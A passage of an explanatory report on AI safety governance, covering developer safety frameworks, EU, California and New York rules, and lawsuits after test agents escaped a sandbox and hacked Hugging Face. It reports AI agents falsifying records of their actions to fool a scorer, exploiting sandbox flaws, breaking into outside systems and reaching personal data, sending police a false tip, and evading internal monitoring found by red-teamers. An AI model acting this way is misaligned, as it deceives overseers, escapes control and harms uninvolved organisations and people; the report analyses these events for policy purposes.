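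The February decision is fair evidence for the charge that Anthropic puts keeping up with its rivals ahead of holding to a firm limit. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is less safe than them, because OpenAI also lets itself relax its safeguards if a competitor does. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

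### Who judges whether the promises are kept

In nearly every case, the company that develops a model also decides whether to release it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on each release. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms, chooses its head, and can act without waiting for its advice. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. For Astra, the public saw only a summary of the report the leadership used to make its decision, partly because the full report contained details useful to attackers.

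The companies also decide when to change the rules. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last three months of that period. Some changes only clarified the text, and one strengthened outside review by giving the Trust more power. Others loosened a requirement soon after it became inconvenient. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then set itself a new deadline of six months. It argued that rushed tests would be worse, which is plausible.

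That admission came from Anthropic's own review, which found other shortfalls. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic judged that every shortfall posed minimal risk, but there were no outside auditors who could challenge that judgment.

Outside ratings mostly grade a company's safety practices in general. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave no developer better than a C+ in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. A low grade may mean that a company promised too little, broke its promises or published too little for anyone to tell.

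OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research test its internal agent monitoring for three weeks. METR published the results in October 2026 as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring that OpenAI had used in July. They also found that reinforcement learning runs weren't monitored when the testing began.

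GPT-5.6 Sol was already at the High level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had promised to protect against misaligned behaviour before any large-scale internal use of such a model, and it suggests monitoring as one of the main protections. But the July failures happened in tests and training, which that promise doesn't clearly cover. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". At least part of the gap was therefore in the promises themselves.

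OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These groups may well discover more failures like the ones METR found in October. Checking whether OpenAI has followed its framework is a separate task. OpenAI has promised to do this itself at least once a year for the version of the framework it wrote to satisfy regulators.

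## What does the law require?

Since January 2026, California can fine a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework, and New York can do the same from January 2027. The European Union goes further and requires "adequate" security for the most capable models. All three also make developers report some incidents. But the two state laws mostly require a report only if an incident causes deaths, injuries or enormous losses, and nobody has reported any of these from the break-in at Hugging Face.

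### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for AI models on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". Under the articles collected in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add other models.

These developers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage, refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use", so an accident during testing can qualify.

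The Act does not define "adequate". A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The security part of that chapter requires a developer to state which attackers it means to keep out. These must include insiders and outside attackers without state backing, a level of protection roughly equal to RAND's SL3. The developer must also encrypt stored weights, restrict access to them, screen staff, use sandboxes to stop models from copying themselves out, and get outside reviews of its security. It must keep a register of everywhere it stores weights. A good register should prevent a developer from missing a checkpoint, as OpenAI did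 in July.

A model is exempt from the security part if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. Open-weight models follow closed ones closely enough that some closed models could become exempt within a year of release, although the exemption compares overall capabilities, not just hacking.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, the Commission has published a standard form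 for these reports.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights and manages the danger of a model getting around oversight inside the company.

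SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for security, so a developer could comply by promising weak protection and delivering it. A developer risks a fine if it promises strong protection and falls short, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

Amendments signed in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, with nearly the same definitions and duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor, Kathy Hochul, had objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also creates an office to administer the law. Large developers must register with the office and pay for it.

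| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | Publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" |
| Time to report | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
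| In force | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $300 million and the Californian one is $1 million per violation.

Both states require a report when a "critical safety incident" occurs. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A spy service could therefore copy GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI would probably not have to report it in either state until someone was hurt or killed as a result. That is far too late, and the EU's five-day deadline is much better suited to theft.

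### Would Hugging Face have counted?

Two other kinds of critical safety incident also require harm. One is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The other is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit either.

The last kind requires no actual harm. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their actions, and the test they were taking, ExploitGym, was designed to test hacking, not deception. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as monitoring, and they got out of the sandbox by exploiting flaws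 rather than through deception. OpenAI could also dispute that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. Filing a report would have been prudent, but it is doubtful that the law required one. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed, because California keeps these reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

The intrusion fits Europe's rules better, since the Code's five-day reporting deadline expressly covers cyberattacks. It is unclear whether that deadline widens the Act's list of harms or only sets a timetable for incidents already on the list. The Act excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release, and nearly all the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. But Commission guidance treats everything built from the same large initial training run as one model, so the Act might still cover the research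 model if it shared that run with a released one.

| Rule | Did the intrusion count? | Deadline, counting from July 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably, unless the research exclusion applies | July 25 |
| SB 53 | Doubtful | August 4 |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Doubtful | July 23 |

OpenAI announced that it was responsible on July 21, before any of these deadlines. An earlier report might have been more useful. On July 4, a week before the attack on Hugging Face began, responders found that someone had taken over the package server. New York's 72-hour deadline starts running when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a broader definition of "incident" could have required a report by July 7.

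The incident rules in the three laws do not require the developer to tell the organisation its agents broke into. Other laws require the victim to report. EU data protection law, for example, gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about most breaches of personal data. But victims have to notice the intrusion first, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed theirs.

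### Washington and London

The United States has no federal law on the security of frontier models. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves but has also expressed openness to more guardrails. Congress may become more active now that Democrats have won control of it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. Like every pending bill, it lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

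The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

The government also reportedly asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6 Sol. No federal AI statute requires a company to agree to such a request or requires officials to explain why they made it.

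Britain has no equivalent of SB 53 either, and AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, mainly covers essential services, data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. As introduced, it would require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, and allow fines of up to £17 million or 4% of turnover. Training a dangerous model would not by itself bring a developer under the bill, though running a large data centre might.

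### Who is liable when nobody intended the intrusion?

Someone who sends an agent to copy the surveying firm's payroll commits a crime, much as if they had broken in by hand. Criminal law is harder to apply when nobody chose the target. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies to people who intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. These conditions protect people who open the wrong file by mistake.

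A model isn't a legal person, so prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had the necessary intent or knowledge. Staff told the agents to attack assigned targets, which didn't include Hugging Face. By late June, staff knew that agents had been misusing the package server, and they let the test continue. That looks careless, but the server belonged to OpenAI, and knowing about its misuse isn't the same as knowing that agents had broken into another company. The legal conclusion would change if someone had watched the agents enter Hugging Face's systems and left them running.

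What OpenAI knew is also central to a civil suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, filed on September 29. The group claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It argues that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order against further hacking, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

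Negligence suits more of these cases because it doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused a loss the law recognises. After July, developers can't easily argue that an escape from a hacking test is unforeseeable. They also can't blame an outside criminal, as a careless company can in an ordinary hacking case, because they were running the model that broke in.

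Recovering the loss is harder, because American courts often refuse to award compensation for negligence when the loss is purely financial, meaning nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Courts disagree about whether copied or deleted data counts as damaged property.

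Suppose a test agent strays into the surveying firm's network and copies the payroll, and the firm spends $40,000 on investigators. A court might treat this expense as purely financial loss and award nothing. If the court allowed the claim but held the firm 25% responsible for leaving a password in a file, the firm would get $30,000, which might not cover its legal fees. The hacking statutes also allow some private suits, but they raise the problem of intent again, and the American statute bars claims over negligently designed software.

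A breach of contract usually doesn't depend on intent either. Hugging Face is in a better position than most victims because OpenAI was its customer, so it could argue that the agents broke its terms of use. Hugging Face would still have to show that those terms cover agents using other people's logins, and such terms often limit damages. The surveying firm has no contract with OpenAI. Contracts will probably matter most between developers and outside testers such as Irregular, because the two sides can agree in advance who pays if a sandbox is badly configured.

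### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked. The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about how carefully it ran its tests.

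In its complaint, California rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. The warnings in May and June support this. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

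Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by sending mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces. Anthropic's four incidents partly support that reply, but they involved far fewer agents. The law also provides no defence based on rivals' accidents.

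The state wants OpenAI to fix the problem, give up profits and pay up to $2,500 per violation. The size of the fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one, the maximum is $200,000. If each person OpenAI misled counts as one, and it misled a million Californians, the maximum is $2.5 billion. An order to fix the problem could matter more than either fine, because a judge could require specific monitoring or containment measures that SB 53 leaves the company to choose.

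### The suit to stop new models

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or releasing new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the attacks on Hugging Face and government sites, and adds that Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and got past a paywall on Georgia's vote-count data. It also quotes company leaders on the chance that AI destroys humanity.

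Private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the danger, as Swenson reports. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the case may survive a challenge on this point.

The remedy the plaintiffs want is much harder to get. Better sandboxes and monitoring could address most of the incidents they describe, and a judge would usually try such measures before stopping five companies' research. The opening of the complaint also describes incidents at only two of the five. The companies' warnings are useful evidence that they knew of the danger, but not that Meta or Google broke into anything.

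State officials have acted faster than Congress. Fifteen state attorneys general had already demanded details from OpenAI in the summer. Congress has held hearings, where METR testified that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

### Should the law set security standards?

The main argument for a mandatory standard is that developers bear only part of the harm from a stolen or escaped model, and competition discourages them from spending more on protection. Lawsuits after the event may not correct this, because a company that can't pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it. In a November filing quoted in the non-profits' complaint, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

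California and New York both considered tougher rules than they enacted. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safeguards against theft and a way to shut models down. An earlier draft of its successor required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law doesn't require these audits, and the maximum fine was cut late in the process from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original bill had fines of $10 million and $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the bill's audit requirement was also removed.

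Opponents point out that technical rules become outdated, so a company might keep paying for measures on an official list after attackers had learned to get around them. A law that required SL5 today would amount to a ban. State rules can also conflict. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's 72-hour deadline as part of another unique state standard, at odds with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. Strict rules in America and Europe would also do little about a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download.

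These are good reasons not to write a list of required security products into a statute, but weaker reasons to leave out audits. A law could require each developer to state which attackers it can withstand, as the EU's Code does, and to have an outsider test the claim. The developer could then change its methods as attacks changed.

Reporting would be easier to fix. The law could require developers to report any unauthorised access by their models to someone else's computer, and to tell the owner, whether or not anyone was hurt. The surveying firm would then find out that an agent had accessed its payroll. California's yearly review of SB 53 won't necessarily lead to this change, because the review is meant to reconsider which models and companies the law covers, not what counts as an incident. New York's office has broader powers to add reporting requirements by regulation. A low threshold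 would produce more paperwork, and the non-profits' complaint refers to thousands of events under investigation across the industry, so regulators might need to accept minor cases in batches.
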